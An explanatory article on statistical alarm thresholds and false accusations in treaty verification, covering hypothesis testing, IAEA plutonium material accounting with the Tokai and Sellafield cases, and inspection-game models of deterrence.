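# False alarms, alarm thresholds and mistaken accusations in treaty verification

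## What an alarm is and the two ways it can be wrong

Treaty verification means checking whether the parties to an international agreement are keeping it. Governments can do this themselves, with satellites, seismographs and intelligence services, or the parties can give the job to an inspectorate such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit civil nuclear plants to check that no material is diverted to weapons. Either way, the evidence is rarely conclusive, because instruments have errors, innocent activity can resemble cheating, and a state that cheats will usually try to hide it. The checker therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough to act on, and at any level it will sometimes suspect a party that complied and sometimes overlook one that did not. Inspectors have faced this choice over plutonium stocks, and governments have faced it over nuclear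 tests and biological weapons. Whoever verified an agreement to limit AI development would face it too.

### From a measurement to an accusation

Arguments about verification often confuse four successive steps. The first is a measurement, such as a seismic trace, a weight of plutonium or a count of missiles. If the measurement passes a level that the checker has set, it raises an alarm, which means only that the evidence needs follow-up. After the follow-up, a government may reach a compliance finding, its formal judgment on whether the other party has kept its obligations. The last step is an accusation, a public or private statement by a government or inspectorate that the party has broken the agreement. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger 1991), a paper from the Livermore weapons laboratory, divides the process in much the same way: the parties take data, analyse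 them, draw a conclusion and then act on it, perhaps by making a public statement or leaving the treaty.

An alarm can lead to several stages of inquiry without any finding or accusation that the state cheated. Under the IAEA's rules, inspectors can seek access to a location to resolve a question or an inconsistency in what a state has declared. If the state's explanations leave the agency unable to do its job, the two sides consult, and the agency may carry out a special inspection, which goes beyond the routine ones.

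A finding also needs a reading of the treaty, which no instrument supplies. In 1987 the Reagan administration listed twelve Soviet violations or likely violations of arms agreements, and the Arms Control Association, a private group that favoured such agreements, answered them point by point. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, judged that six of the disagreements were about the facts alone, two were about what the treaties' words meant, and two were about both.

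Political pressure tends to blur the steps. Allan Krass's 1985 chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *The politics of verification*, describes officials who press analysts to say what the data mean as well as what they show, and to resolve ambiguities the analysts would rather leave open. O'Neill partly blames vocabulary, because specialists talk of "detecting" a violation as if the evidence were a yes or a no, when it nearly always comes in degrees.

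### The threshold and the two errors

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each side used seismographs to estimate the other's yields, but such estimates have random error. O'Neill notes that a 150-kiloton explosion might by chance produce an estimate of 200 kilotons. A reading above the limit therefore does not prove a violation, and a test that violates the limit can still produce a reading below it.

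A statistical hypothesis test is a rule for choosing between two explanations of the same reading. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) applies it to inspections. The null hypothesis is that the party behaves legally, and the alternative is that it behaves illegally. The inspectorate raises an alarm when it rejects the null hypothesis. Rejecting it when the party behaved legally is a false alarm, which has probability α. Accepting it when the party behaved illegally is a missed violation, which has probability β, so the detection probability is 1 − β.

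Suppose that readings from a complying party form a bell curve around zero, measured in standard deviations, and that readings from a violator form a curve of the same width around a higher value, d. The curves overlap. The checker picks an alarm threshold z and raises an alarm at any reading above it. If Φ(x) stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

α = 1 − Φ(z)

1 − β = Φ(d − z)

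The first line is the part of the compliance curve above the threshold, and the second is the part of the violation curve above it. With the curves three standard deviations apart (d = 3), moving the threshold has these effects:

| Threshold z | False alarms, α | Detection, 1 − β | Missed violations, β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.28 | 10% | 96% | 4% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 91% | 9% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 25% |
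| 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% | 54% |

With each row down, the checker accuses fewer innocent parties but misses more guilty ones. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that a checker who wants no false alarms must never raise an alarm, and so misses every violation. At the other extreme, a government challenges its partner whatever the reading, which Weissenberger treats as equivalent to having no treaty.

The checker can reduce both errors together only by moving the curves further apart, with better instruments or more readings. Increasing d to 4 raises detection from 75% to 95% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The distance between the curves also depends on the size of the violation, since a 160-kiloton test is much harder to tell from a legal one than a 300-kiloton test is. A detection probability therefore means little unless the violation it refers to is specified.

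A detection probability also means little without the false-alarm rate. In 1979 the US defense secretary, Harold Brown, described a scale then used by American intelligence agencies, which counted a 90 to 100% chance of detecting a violation as "high confidence". O'Neill objects that anyone can score 100% on such a scale by always declaring a violation, however weak the evidence. He would instead plot the detection probability against the false-alarm probability for every possible threshold. The curve describes the monitoring system, and the user picks a point on it by choosing a threshold. Engineers and doctors call this plot the receiver operating characteristic.

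### Why most alarms can be false

Both α and β describe how a procedure performs over many uses. *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933), which set out a general method for finding the best test of a hypothesis, makes this explicit. A statistician who follows such a procedure may know that he will reject a true hypothesis no more than, say, once in a hundred times, but the procedure gives him no information on whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case, which is what a government wants to know when it receives an alarm.

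Working out how likely an alarm is to be real requires the base rate, which is the share of cases that are real violations before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sites are violating, and a test detects 90% of violators but also raises an alarm at 5% of innocent sites. The test catches 9 of the 10 violators and raises false alarms at about 50 of the 990 innocent sites, so only about 15% of the alarms are real. If half the sites were violating, the same test would give 450 true alarms and 25 false ones, and about 95% would be real.

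The same arithmetic applies when governments screen their own employees with lie detectors. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council imagined testing 10,000 security employees, 10 of them spies, with a polygraph more accurate than any in field use. Depending on the threshold, between 95 and 99.5% of the people who failed would be innocent. Among 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 2 to 17% of those who failed the same test would be innocent. The council found that the base rate affects the number of innocent people who fail for each guilty person caught far more than either the test's accuracy or the threshold does.

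With a higher threshold, a larger share of alarms are real, but more violators are missed. In the 1,000-site example, a threshold with 1% false alarms and 75% detection would give about 10 false alarms and 7 or 8 true ones. More than 40% of alarms would then be real, but two or three violators would go undetected instead of one.

Checking the alarms a second time usually works better. If a second test of the same quality, with errors independent of the first, is run on the original 59 sites, it will confirm about 8 of the 9 violators and only 2 or 3 of the 50 innocent sites. Roughly three quarters of the remaining cases are then real. O'Neill's example is a seismic network combined with a treaty right to drill for radioactivity wherever the network signals an explosion. Drilling would bring false alarms close to zero, though some explosions might still go undetected. But if some innocent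 activity sets off both tests in the same way, the second adds almost nothing.

A government that made an accusation after every alarm in the example would be wrong about five times out of six. This error rate is the statistical reason for keeping alarms and accusations separate.

### How strong the evidence should be

The right threshold depends on the harm each error does as well as on the base rate, because one error may be much worse than the other. O'Neill starts from the value that a government places on each of four outcomes: accusing a violator, accusing a complier, leaving a violator alone and leaving a complier alone. The government should accuse when accusing has a higher expected value than staying silent. The same reasoning works for an alarm, with different values.

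The strength of the evidence enters as a likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing this evidence if the party is violating, divided by the probability of seeing it if the party is complying. A ratio of 1 is worthless as evidence, and a ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of a violation by ten. Call the base rate p. The cost of a false alarm is how much worse off the checker is for raising an alarm against a complier than for leaving it alone, and the cost of a missed violation is how much worse off it is for leaving a violator alone than for raising an alarm. O'Neill's condition then rearranges into a rule. Raise an alarm when

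likelihood ratio > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm / (p × cost of a missed violation)

With a base rate of 1% and a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 0.99 / (0.01 × 20), or about 5. On the bell curves with d = 3, that puts the threshold at about 2.03, with 2% false alarms and 83% detection. For a reading exactly at the threshold, the odds are still 20 to 1 that the site is innocent. Raising an alarm at those odds is reasonable if it leads only to a request for an explanation.

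If a false accusation does as much damage as letting a violator go unaccused, the required ratio rises to 99, and the government should accuse only if a violation is more likely than not. If a false accusation is four times as damaging, the ratio rises to 396, and the probability of a violation has to exceed 80%. The same evidence can therefore justify an alarm but fall far short of justifying an accusation, so a government can raise the alarm without accusing anyone and still be consistent.

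The likelihood ratio is also the right quantity to set a threshold on. Neyman and Pearson's theory shows that, for any chosen false-alarm rate, the test that raises an alarm when this ratio is high misses the fewest violations. When the two bell curves have the same width, this test is equivalent to the simple threshold described above. But in an example from Avenhaus and Krieger, a violator's readings scatter twice as widely as a complier's, and the best test raises an alarm at very low readings as well as at high ones, because a complier would seldom produce either.

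### Where the costs come from

A false alarm results in at least a wasted inspection and some loss of goodwill. Krass quotes the complaint that questions about compliance strain arms negotiations even when the parties resolve those questions. If the false alarm leads to a false accusation, the accused state may retaliate with charges of its own or obstruct the next inspection, and other governments will be slower to believe the accuser when it is right. The National Research Council lists similar harms from polygraph screening: the expense of investigating mostly innocent people, lower morale, and the loss of good people who fail the test or never apply.

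A missed violation lets the cheater keep whatever it gained. It also weakens deterrence, since a party that expects to escape notice has less reason to comply. A clean result can also create a false sense of security and lead officials to relax their other precautions. The council raises this danger about spies who pass the polygraph, and it applies to treaties too.

No statistic can put these things on one scale. Krass asks how high the probability of detecting a secret nuclear test ought to be. A cautious government might insist on 90%, while another might think a 30% risk of exposure is enough to deter a cheat. He concludes that there is no objective answer, because it depends on how hostile the parties are and what each would gain or lose. He also discusses a proposed ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, under which monitors could have missed secret production equal to 1% of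 the American stockpile each year. A miss of that size looks negligible in military terms but could do enormous political harm, because it is enough material for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown warned that a president who called such monitoring adequate would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

Neyman and Pearson wrote that mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but that the balance between them "must be left to the investigator". They used Laplace's question of how many judges' votes it should take to convict a prisoner as an example. The answer, they said, depends on whether the penalty is death or a fine, and on how dangerous released criminals are. For polygraphs, the National Research Council would have elected officials or their appointees choose the balance.

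The base rate, p, is almost as open to dispute. Nobody has a count of past violations from which to calculate it, so in practice it is a judgment about the other side's intentions. Suppose two analysts see the same evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10. One starts from a 1% chance of cheating and ends at 9%, while the other starts from 20% and ends at 71%. O'Neill thinks both are reasoning correctly, so more argument about the evidence will not bring them to agree. The base rate also changes once monitoring begins, because a party that knows it is being watched can adjust its behaviour to the threshold.

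## Nuclear material accounting: an alarm threshold set by statistics

The IAEA sets a numerical false-alarm rate before its inspectors see the evidence. It can do so because it mainly checks accounts. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, opened for signature in 1968, requires states without nuclear weapons to put all their civil nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Removing material counts as diversion whether the purpose is weapons or unknown. *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) traces the use of statistical decision theory in verification to this treaty. Earlier mathematical work, on a nuclear test ban, had paid less attention to measurement error, which is unavoidable in plutonium accounting.

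### Material unaccounted for

The operator of a nuclear plant divides it into accounting areas, takes stock of each one, usually once a year, and calculates

material unaccounted for (MUF) = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A positive figure is a shortfall and a negative one is an apparent gain. Inspectors compare the figure with the significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The IAEA (2022) defines this quantity in its safeguards glossary as the approximate amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture.

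At most reactors the MUF should be zero, because the fuel comes in separate assemblies that inspectors can count, and any other figure indicates a problem such as an accounting error. At a reprocessing plant, the MUF would be exactly zero only by chance. The plant dissolves spent fuel in acid to recover the plutonium, and the operator can only estimate the amount by weighing, sampling and chemical analysis. Some plutonium also sticks to the equipment, some leaves in waste that is hard to measure, and some decays in storage.

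Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, the manual for a piece of accounting software from Sandia National Laboratories, gives the usual model of a single measurement:

measured value = true value × (1 + r + s)

Here r is a random error, which differs with each measurement, and s is a systematic error, such as one from a bad calibration, which stays the same until somebody recalibrates the instrument. Suppose a plant receives 8,000 kg of plutonium in a year, in 100 batches of 80 kg, and measures each batch with a 1% error (0.8 kg). If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the year's total is only 8 kg. If they all come from one badly calibrated instrument, it is 80 kg.

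### A threshold of 132 kilograms

For a plutonium reprocessing plant, the IAEA expects an overall uncertainty of 1% when the operator closes the balance, a standard that dates from the 1970s. At a plant handling 8,000 kg a year, the standard deviation of the MUF, σ, is therefore 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The two bell curves are now centred on zero, if nothing is missing, and on the amount lost. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the alarm threshold has to be 1.645σ above zero, which is about 132 kg. For the test to detect a loss with 95% probability, the centre of the second curve must lie another 1.645σ above the threshold, so the loss must be 3.29σ, or about 263 kg. That is 33 significant quantities. Smaller losses fare as follows:

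| Plutonium removed during the year | Chance of an alarm |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

The test is nearly useless for detecting the loss of a single significant quantity, because it raises an alarm almost as often when nothing is missing. Detecting a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability at the same false-alarm rate would require a σ of 2.4 kg, which means measuring the plant's throughput to 0.03% instead of 1%.

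The actual false alarm rate may not be 5%, because the usual test treats the estimated σ as if it were the true one. If the true σ were 100 kg instead of 80 kg, the same threshold would give false alarms more than 9% of the time. The estimate also leaves out some innocent causes of a shortfall, such as a miscopied figure or plutonium stuck in a pipe, so the 5% rate does not account for them.

### More frequent balances

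A yearly balance is also slow. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn pure plutonium compounds into weapon components in one to three weeks. NPEC's *Unsafeguardable* cites the agency's traditional goal of detecting the diversion of separated plutonium within a month. Monthly balances give earlier warning. They also make each test more sensitive, because less plutonium passes through the plant between tests.

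The example plant processes 667 kg a month, so a 1% error is 6.7 kg. We assume for now that the operator recalibrates every month, which makes the monthly errors independent, and we ignore errors in measuring the stock. If each monthly test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of a year without a false alarm is 0.95^12, or 54%, so an honest operator has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. To reduce that yearly chance to 5%, the inspectorate has to lower each test's false-alarm rate to about 0.43%, which raises the threshold from 1.64 to 2.63 standard deviations. The chance of detecting a sudden 8 kg loss in the month it happens then drops from 33% to 8%.

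Whether the monthly tests are worth having depends on how the material leaves. On the same assumptions, the chances of an alarm when 25 kg goes missing, with a yearly false-alarm rate of 5% in both columns, are:

| How the 25 kg leaves | Twelve monthly tests | One test on the year's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All in one month | 87% | 29% |
| In equal parts over twelve months | 12% | 29% |

A diverter who knows about the monthly tests will take a little at a time. According to Shoman's summary, Rudolf Avenhaus and a colleague, Jaech, found that the best way to detect a loss of a given size over a fixed period, however the diverter spreads it, is to add up all the intermediate MUFs and test only the total. The extra balances allow faster detection but do not necessarily make it more sensitive.

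Stock-taking also limits what a plant can detect. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) cites a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that weekly stock-taking could reveal the sudden loss of 8 kg at a large plant. But a full stock-taking, with the equipment cleaned out, takes about a week. Operators who want frequent balances therefore use near-real-time accountancy, in which they measure or estimate the plutonium inside the running process. The errors in these figures do not shrink when the period between balances gets shorter. Suppose the example plant always has 300 kg in its tanks and pipes, and each stock measurement has an independent error of 1%. The smallest loss that a weekly test at a 5% false-alarm rate detects with 95% probability then rises from 5 kg to 15 kg, which is back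 above a significant quantity.

Sequential tests are a compromise between judging each balance alone and waiting for the year's total. One that Shoman's software offers, Page's test, keeps a running score:

new score = old score + x − k, or zero if that is negative

Here x is the latest MUF in standard deviations and k is a fixed allowance. The software first corrects x for errors that consecutive balances share, because one period's closing stock is the next period's opening stock. Without a loss, the allowance keeps pulling the score back towards zero. A steady loss makes the score climb, and the inspectorate raises an alarm when it passes a set level. With k at 0.5 and the alarm level at 4, weekly tests produce a false alarm about once in 340 weeks and take about eight weeks on average to detect a steady loss of one standard deviation a week.

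### How inspectors resolve an alarm

When a MUF passes the threshold, inspectors first check for errors in the records and measurements. They compare the operator's accounting records with the operating records and the state's reports, looking for a wrong entry or a shipment booked twice, and ask the operator for an explanation. They also remeasure items or send samples to a laboratory for more exact analysis. If these checks confirm the figures, inspectors look for material left in the plant's pipes, filters and glove boxes (the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium). Instruments outside the equipment can estimate the amount from the neutrons the material gives off, but taking the equipment apart and cleaning it is more reliable.

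Remeasurement also guards against false records. A diverter can leave the records honest and hope that the loss disappears into the uncertainty of the MUF, or he can take material from a container and leave its recorded contents unchanged. In the second case the MUF shows nothing, and inspectors have to find the container. The IAEA has a formula for how many to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of containers, β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of containers a diverter would have to empty. With 100 containers of 2 kg each, a diverter who wants 8 kg has to empty four, and inspectors have to check 44 to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of those. If the diverter instead takes a little from every container, any container the inspectors pick will have material missing, but only a very accurate measurement will detect the loss.

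The agency uses stronger terms as the evidence grows. An inconsistency in the records is a "discrepancy". A significant shortfall in a material balance is a "possible anomaly", meaning something unusual that might result from diversion. If nobody can find an innocent cause, the agency may determine that declared material is unaccountably missing. Non-compliance, the violation of a safeguards agreement, is a further step, and the agency's Board of Governors decides how to respond. The agency usually reports inspection results to the state within 60 days, including any discrepancies and whether they have been resolved. After the yearly stock-taking, it sends the state a separate statement that includes the MUF.

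### Tokai and Sellafield

The search for material held up in equipment can take years. In 1988 a plant at Tokai in Japan began making reactor fuel from plutonium powder, and the powder soon started to collect inside its glove boxes. By 1994, according to Lyman, the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. The operator had expected each box to retain about 1.5 kg, but Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reported that three of the 17 boxes contained 43 kg. Japanese officials said they knew where the plutonium was and that IAEA inspectors had verified it.

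This was hard to verify, because the system that measured the powder through the walls of the boxes had an uncertainty of about 15%, which for 69 kg is more than 10 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the boxes, the inspectors could not rule out, with 95% confidence, that a significant quantity had gone elsewhere. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open and measure the contents directly, but the operator refused. In May 1994 the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the dispute public. The operator then shut the plant and spent $100 million on removing old boxes and installing new ones. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

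So most of the plutonium had been in the equipment, and anyone who had accused Japan of diverting it would have been wrong. The unresolved discrepancy still did political damage. The physicist Jinzaburo Takagi, a critic of Japan's plutonium programme, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*) that this was probably not diversion, but that other countries might think it was if the IAEA could not locate the material. North Korea, under pressure over a smaller amount, soon used the affair to accuse the inspectors of double standards in a statement that the agency circulated as *Communication Dated 3 June 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994).

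A reprocessing plant on the same site shows how far small errors can accumulate. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the spent fuel it received should have contained. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told UN News (2003) that he remained confident nothing had been diverted. That April, The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that, by the government's new breakdown, 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed and 12 kg had probably stayed in discarded fuel tubes, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely.

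The Sellafield case ended sooner and with less certainty. In February 2005, the annual British figures showed a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg at Sellafield, the reprocessing site in north-west England. Ball (2005), in *Plutonium books don't balance at UK plant*, wrote that this was enough for seven bombs but that the material might never have existed. The UK Atomic Energy Authority told The Irish Times that the figure was within international standards for such a plant and that there was no evidence of a real loss (*'Missing' Sellafield plutonium is auditing error, says UK*).

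Both statements can be true and still leave open whether any plutonium was diverted. At the example plant with a σ of 80 kg, an operator who had lost nothing would report a shortfall of 29.6 kg or more in over a third of years. The likelihood ratio between an 8 kg diversion and no diversion would be about 1.03, so the figure would be almost no evidence either way. The previous figure was also a shortfall, of 19 kg, according to the Huddersfield Examiner's *Plant loses plutonium*. Random errors should produce gains as often as losses, so a long run of shortfalls would suggest a systematic cause, but two years are too few to show one.

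A few months later Sellafield found a real loss. A leaking pipe in its Thorp reprocessing plant had spilled about 190 kg of plutonium in solution inside the building. The leak had begun in the summer of 2004, after the period that the 29.6 kg figure covered. Lyman notes that the first sign came from the plant's material accounts, when staff noticed an unusual difference between what the plant should have received and what it measured. Several safety instruments had failed, and the accounts showed the loss only about eight months after the leak began.

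### Do the thresholds hide bomb-sized losses?

Critics of safeguards say that the numbers show how weak material accounting is at large plants. Miller calculated in 1990 that at Rokkasho, a large Japanese reprocessing plant then still in planning, a yearly balance would reliably detect only a loss of 246 kg or more, over 30 significant quantities. The IAEA had admitted that it could not detect a loss of 8 kg at such plants, and for a time it worked to a looser goal set by the same 3.29σ rule. It later dropped that goal, which Lyman thinks may have served to hide how poor the method was. He also considers the 5% false-alarm rate, which the agency's advisers recommended in the 1970s, too low for a world worried about nuclear terrorism. He argues that plutonium plants should put up with false alarms, as airline passengers do at security checks.

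The first complaint is hard to rebut directly because its arithmetic is right. Acting on the second would not help much. At the example plant, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would increase the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss from 6% to only 23%.

The agency therefore backs up the accounts with seals on containers, cameras in the rooms where material moves, and inspections, some of them at short notice. It also checks the plant against its declared design to rule out pipes or doors that the cameras don't cover. Unlike accounting, these measures have a sensitivity that does not depend on the plant's throughput. Somebody carrying 8 kg of plutonium past a camera is as visible at a large plant as at a small one. But a camera covers only the routes in its view, and if a seal breaks or a recording fails, inspectors have to fall back on the accounts.

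The IAEA has moved away from Lyman's advice on false alarms. It now gives 1% as its example of a suitable false alarm rate, chosen in advance to limit the number of discrepancies that inspectors must investigate, and describes thresholds of two or three standard deviations. At the example plant, a 1% false alarm rate puts the threshold at 186 kg, and the test has a 95% probability of detecting a loss of about 318 kg. The expected uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing is still 1%, as when Miller wrote. Inspectors also track the running total of MUF over several years and test their own measurements against the operator's.

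The agency no longer relies on one yearly test alone. It sets detection targets for each state, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given time, and picks a mix of measures to meet them. In a report by its Director General on this approach, the IAEA (2014) kept material accountancy "at the core" of safeguards and promised to concentrate on the most sensitive stages of the fuel cycle, with less mechanical repetition of routine checks.

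How well the mix works against a determined cheat is harder to calculate than σ. The team that designed the safeguards at Rokkasho said the most important factor in their success was open and full cooperation between the agency, the state and the operator. Lyman replies that a state intent on diversion would not cooperate.

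## Inspection games: choosing an alarm threshold when the other side can react

A state that planned to divert plutonium would choose its method with the inspectors' tests in mind. If the inspectors relied on monthly tests, for instance, the state would take a little at a time. Inspectors can use statistics to calculate the probability of detecting any violation they specify, but not to predict which violation the state will choose or whether it will cheat at all. The alarm threshold influences both decisions.

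Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, treats the threshold and the violation as the moves of two players. Avenhaus and colleagues call such a model an inspection game, and would ideally use it to find an inspection scheme that induces the other side to comply. The inspector's main aim is then to deter cheating, and catching cheats matters mostly because it helps to deter them.

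### The deterrence condition

Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, set out the standard game. The inspected party decides whether to comply, the inspector decides whether to raise an alarm, and each outcome has a value for each of them:

| Outcome | Inspected party | Inspector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance, no alarm | 0 | 0 |
| Compliance, false alarm | −h | −e |
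| Violation, alarm | −b | −a |
| Violation, no alarm | +1 | −1 |

The party's payoffs are measured in units of its gain from an undetected violation, so b = 2 means a penalty twice that gain. The harm a false alarm does to an innocent party, h, is smaller than b. For the inspector, e and a are both between 0 and 1. A detected violation still counts as a loss, because the safeguards failed to prevent it. An alarm in this game includes the follow-up, which always establishes the truth.

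With false-alarm probability α and missed-violation probability β, the party can expect

from complying: −hα

from violating: −b(1 − β) + β = (1 + b)β − b

Complying is at least as good as violating when

β ≤ (b − hα) / (1 + b)

This is the deterrence condition. Its right-hand side shrinks as α grows, so false alarms weaken deterrence. A party that suffers from alarms even when it complies has less to lose by cheating.

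Take b = 1 and h = 0.5. The detection probability, 1 − β, then has to be at least 50% plus a quarter of the false-alarm rate. On the bell curves of the first section, with the curves two standard deviations apart (d = 2), a threshold of about 1.99 just meets the condition. It gives 2.4% false alarms and a detection probability of 50.6%. At any higher threshold there are fewer false alarms, but cheating pays. The smallest false-alarm rate that still deters depends heavily on the quality of the measurements:

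| Distance between the curves, d | Smallest α that deters | Detection probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 62% | 65% |
| 1 | 19% | 55% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 51% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 50% |

The first row corresponds to a diversion of 8 kg at the example reprocessing plant, where the standard deviation was 80 kg. If the penalty equaled the gain, inspectors using a yearly material balance could deter that diversion only by accusing an honest operator in more than half of years.

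The condition must use the β for the violation that is hardest to detect, since a cheat will choose that one. When the diverter could take 25 kg in whatever way suited them, the test on the year's total detected the loss with a probability of 29% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. With h still at 0.5, the test would deter diversion only if the penalty were at least two and a half times the gain. Avenhaus and Zamir also study a harder game, in which early detection is valuable and the diverter can stop halfway if the first balance looks too risky. The equations were too complex to solve exactly, so they solved them numerically.

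### Announcing the test in advance

Suppose first that each side decides without knowing the other's decision. Neither full compliance nor certain cheating can then last. If the inspector were sure that the party complied, every alarm would be false and the inspector would do best never to raise one, but without alarms the party would cheat. If the inspector were sure that the party cheated, the inspector would always raise an alarm, and the party would do better to comply.

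Avenhaus and Zamir show that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by departing alone. The inspector uses the threshold at which the deterrence condition holds as an equality, so the party is indifferent between cheating and complying. The party cheats just often enough to make that threshold the inspector's best choice. We can find this cheating rate by solving the first section's cost rule for the base rate. In the example, a reading at the threshold is 7.2 times as likely from a violator as from a complier. If e = 0.2 and a = 0.5, the inspector will choose this threshold only if the party cheats about 5% of the time. Without any evidence, the rate would be 29%. A decent test therefore reduces cheating a great deal but doesn't eliminate it.

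In what game theorists call inspector leadership, the inspector announces the test first and commits to it. The idea comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg's work on pricing in the 1930s, and Michael Maschler applied it to inspections in 1966. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, find that the inspector should announce the false-alarm rate at which the deterrence condition holds as an equality, which is the same rate as before. But the party now complies, even though it is indifferent between complying and cheating. If it did cheat, the inspector could make compliance the better choice by announcing a very slightly higher rate.

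In the example, commitment cuts the inspector's expected loss from 0.044 to 0.005, about a ninth of what it was. The inspected party's expected loss is 0.012 either way. The inspector benefits only because the party knows the inspector will act on the announced threshold.

A similar result holds when inspections are scarce. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, analyses an inspector who has fewer visits than periods to cover. An inspector who publicly commits to a random schedule uses the same probabilities as one who makes no announcement, and the inspected party responds to the commitment by behaving legally as long as inspections remain.

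The weak point is that the inspector may not keep its commitment. Once the announcement has worked, the inspector has every reason to think that any alarm is false, and would save trouble by ignoring it. Weissenberger notes the same temptation in his model, where a government that has secured compliance would like to accept every reading. O'Neill refuses to assume that a government can bind itself unless the modeller can name something political that would make it keep its commitment.

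In their 2020 book, Avenhaus and Krieger argue that leadership suits inspections particularly well, because an inspectorate can credibly publish its procedure and keep to it, while a party that means to cheat can hardly announce its plan. That seems right for an agency like the IAEA, which fixes its false-alarm rates in advance and follows a set routine for each discrepancy. The argument is less convincing for a government deciding whether to accuse a rival in the middle of other negotiations, because nothing compels it to speak and it will weigh the diplomatic consequences at the time.

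### A partner whose motives are unknown

Weissenberger drops the earlier assumption that the inspector knows what the other side wants, and allows for three types of treaty partner. A complier keeps the treaty whether or not anyone checks, a violator breaks it under any available verification system, and a deterrable partner would like to cheat but will comply if the risk is high enough. The government does not know which type it faces and can only assign a probability to each.

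Unlike the party in the standard game, his deterrable partner would rather be caught cheating than be falsely accused while complying, because a caught cheat keeps some of what it gained. In the notation above, h is now larger than b. The deterrence condition has the same form, but too many false alarms can now prevent deterrence. With b = 1, h = 1.5 and d = 2, deterrence works only if the false-alarm rate is between about 2.5% and 66%. With d = 1, no threshold deters cheating. Weissenberger would class a partner with these preferences as a violator when the government has only the poorer instruments, although better instruments would make it deterrable.

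The government can set the threshold that just deters, or it can accept everything and not verify. Call the probability of a deterrable partner D and that of a violator V. Put the value of accepted compliance at 1 and that of an undetected violation at 0, and let c be the cost of a false alarm and v the value of catching a violation instead of missing it. Weissenberger's comparison then rearranges into a rule. Verifying is better than not verifying when

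D + V × v × (1 − β) > (1 − V) × c × α

The left side is the benefit of verification, which makes deterrable partners comply and lets the government limit some of the harm from violators. The right side is the harm from false alarms against everyone else. If there are no violators, the rule reduces to D > cα. With c = 0.2 and a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, verification is worth having if the chance that the partner would cheat when unwatched exceeds 0.5%. No verification is the better choice only if the government has great trust in the partner or its instruments are very bad. The rule leaves out what the system costs to run, which would raise the required chance of cheating somewhat.

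An intermediate policy is for the government to give up on deterrence, assume that a deterrable partner will cheat, and apply the ordinary cost rule with D as the base rate. This raises the threshold, so the government gets fewer false alarms but catches only flagrant violations. Weissenberger finds that this policy is best when D is small and the deterrent threshold is best when D is large. With the costs used here, the switch comes when D is around half a percent.

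Under these conditions, with no violator type in the model, having no verification is strictly the best policy only if v = 0, meaning that catching a violation does nothing to reduce the damage. If v is even slightly positive, some very high threshold does better, although the advantage becomes negligible as trust grows. Weissenberger, writing in January 1991 as American fears of the Soviet Union receded, thought this helped explain why some specialists had begun to argue for less strict verification.

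### Why a better test can leave more doubt

In the 1980s, Reagan administration officials wanted verification to leave as little ambiguity as possible about Soviet compliance. Eugene Rostow, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, promised in 1981 to seek provisions that would limit ambiguous situations. O'Neill objects that a government can improve its verification system and become less sure what an incriminating signal means.

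In his model, one government watches another and decides whether to accuse it. The watching government does not know how much the other would gain by cheating and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Getting caught costs the cheat 1, and for simplicity a complier loses nothing if accused. Both sides know how good the test is, neither can commit in advance, and each plays its equilibrium strategy. O'Neill compares two tests that return a plain "guilty" or "innocent":

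| | Old test | New test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a "guilty" signal if the party cheats | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of a "guilty" signal if it complies | 20% | 10% |
| How often the party cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Probability of cheating after a "guilty" signal | 63% | 50% |
| Probability of cheating after an "innocent" signal | 50% | 3% |

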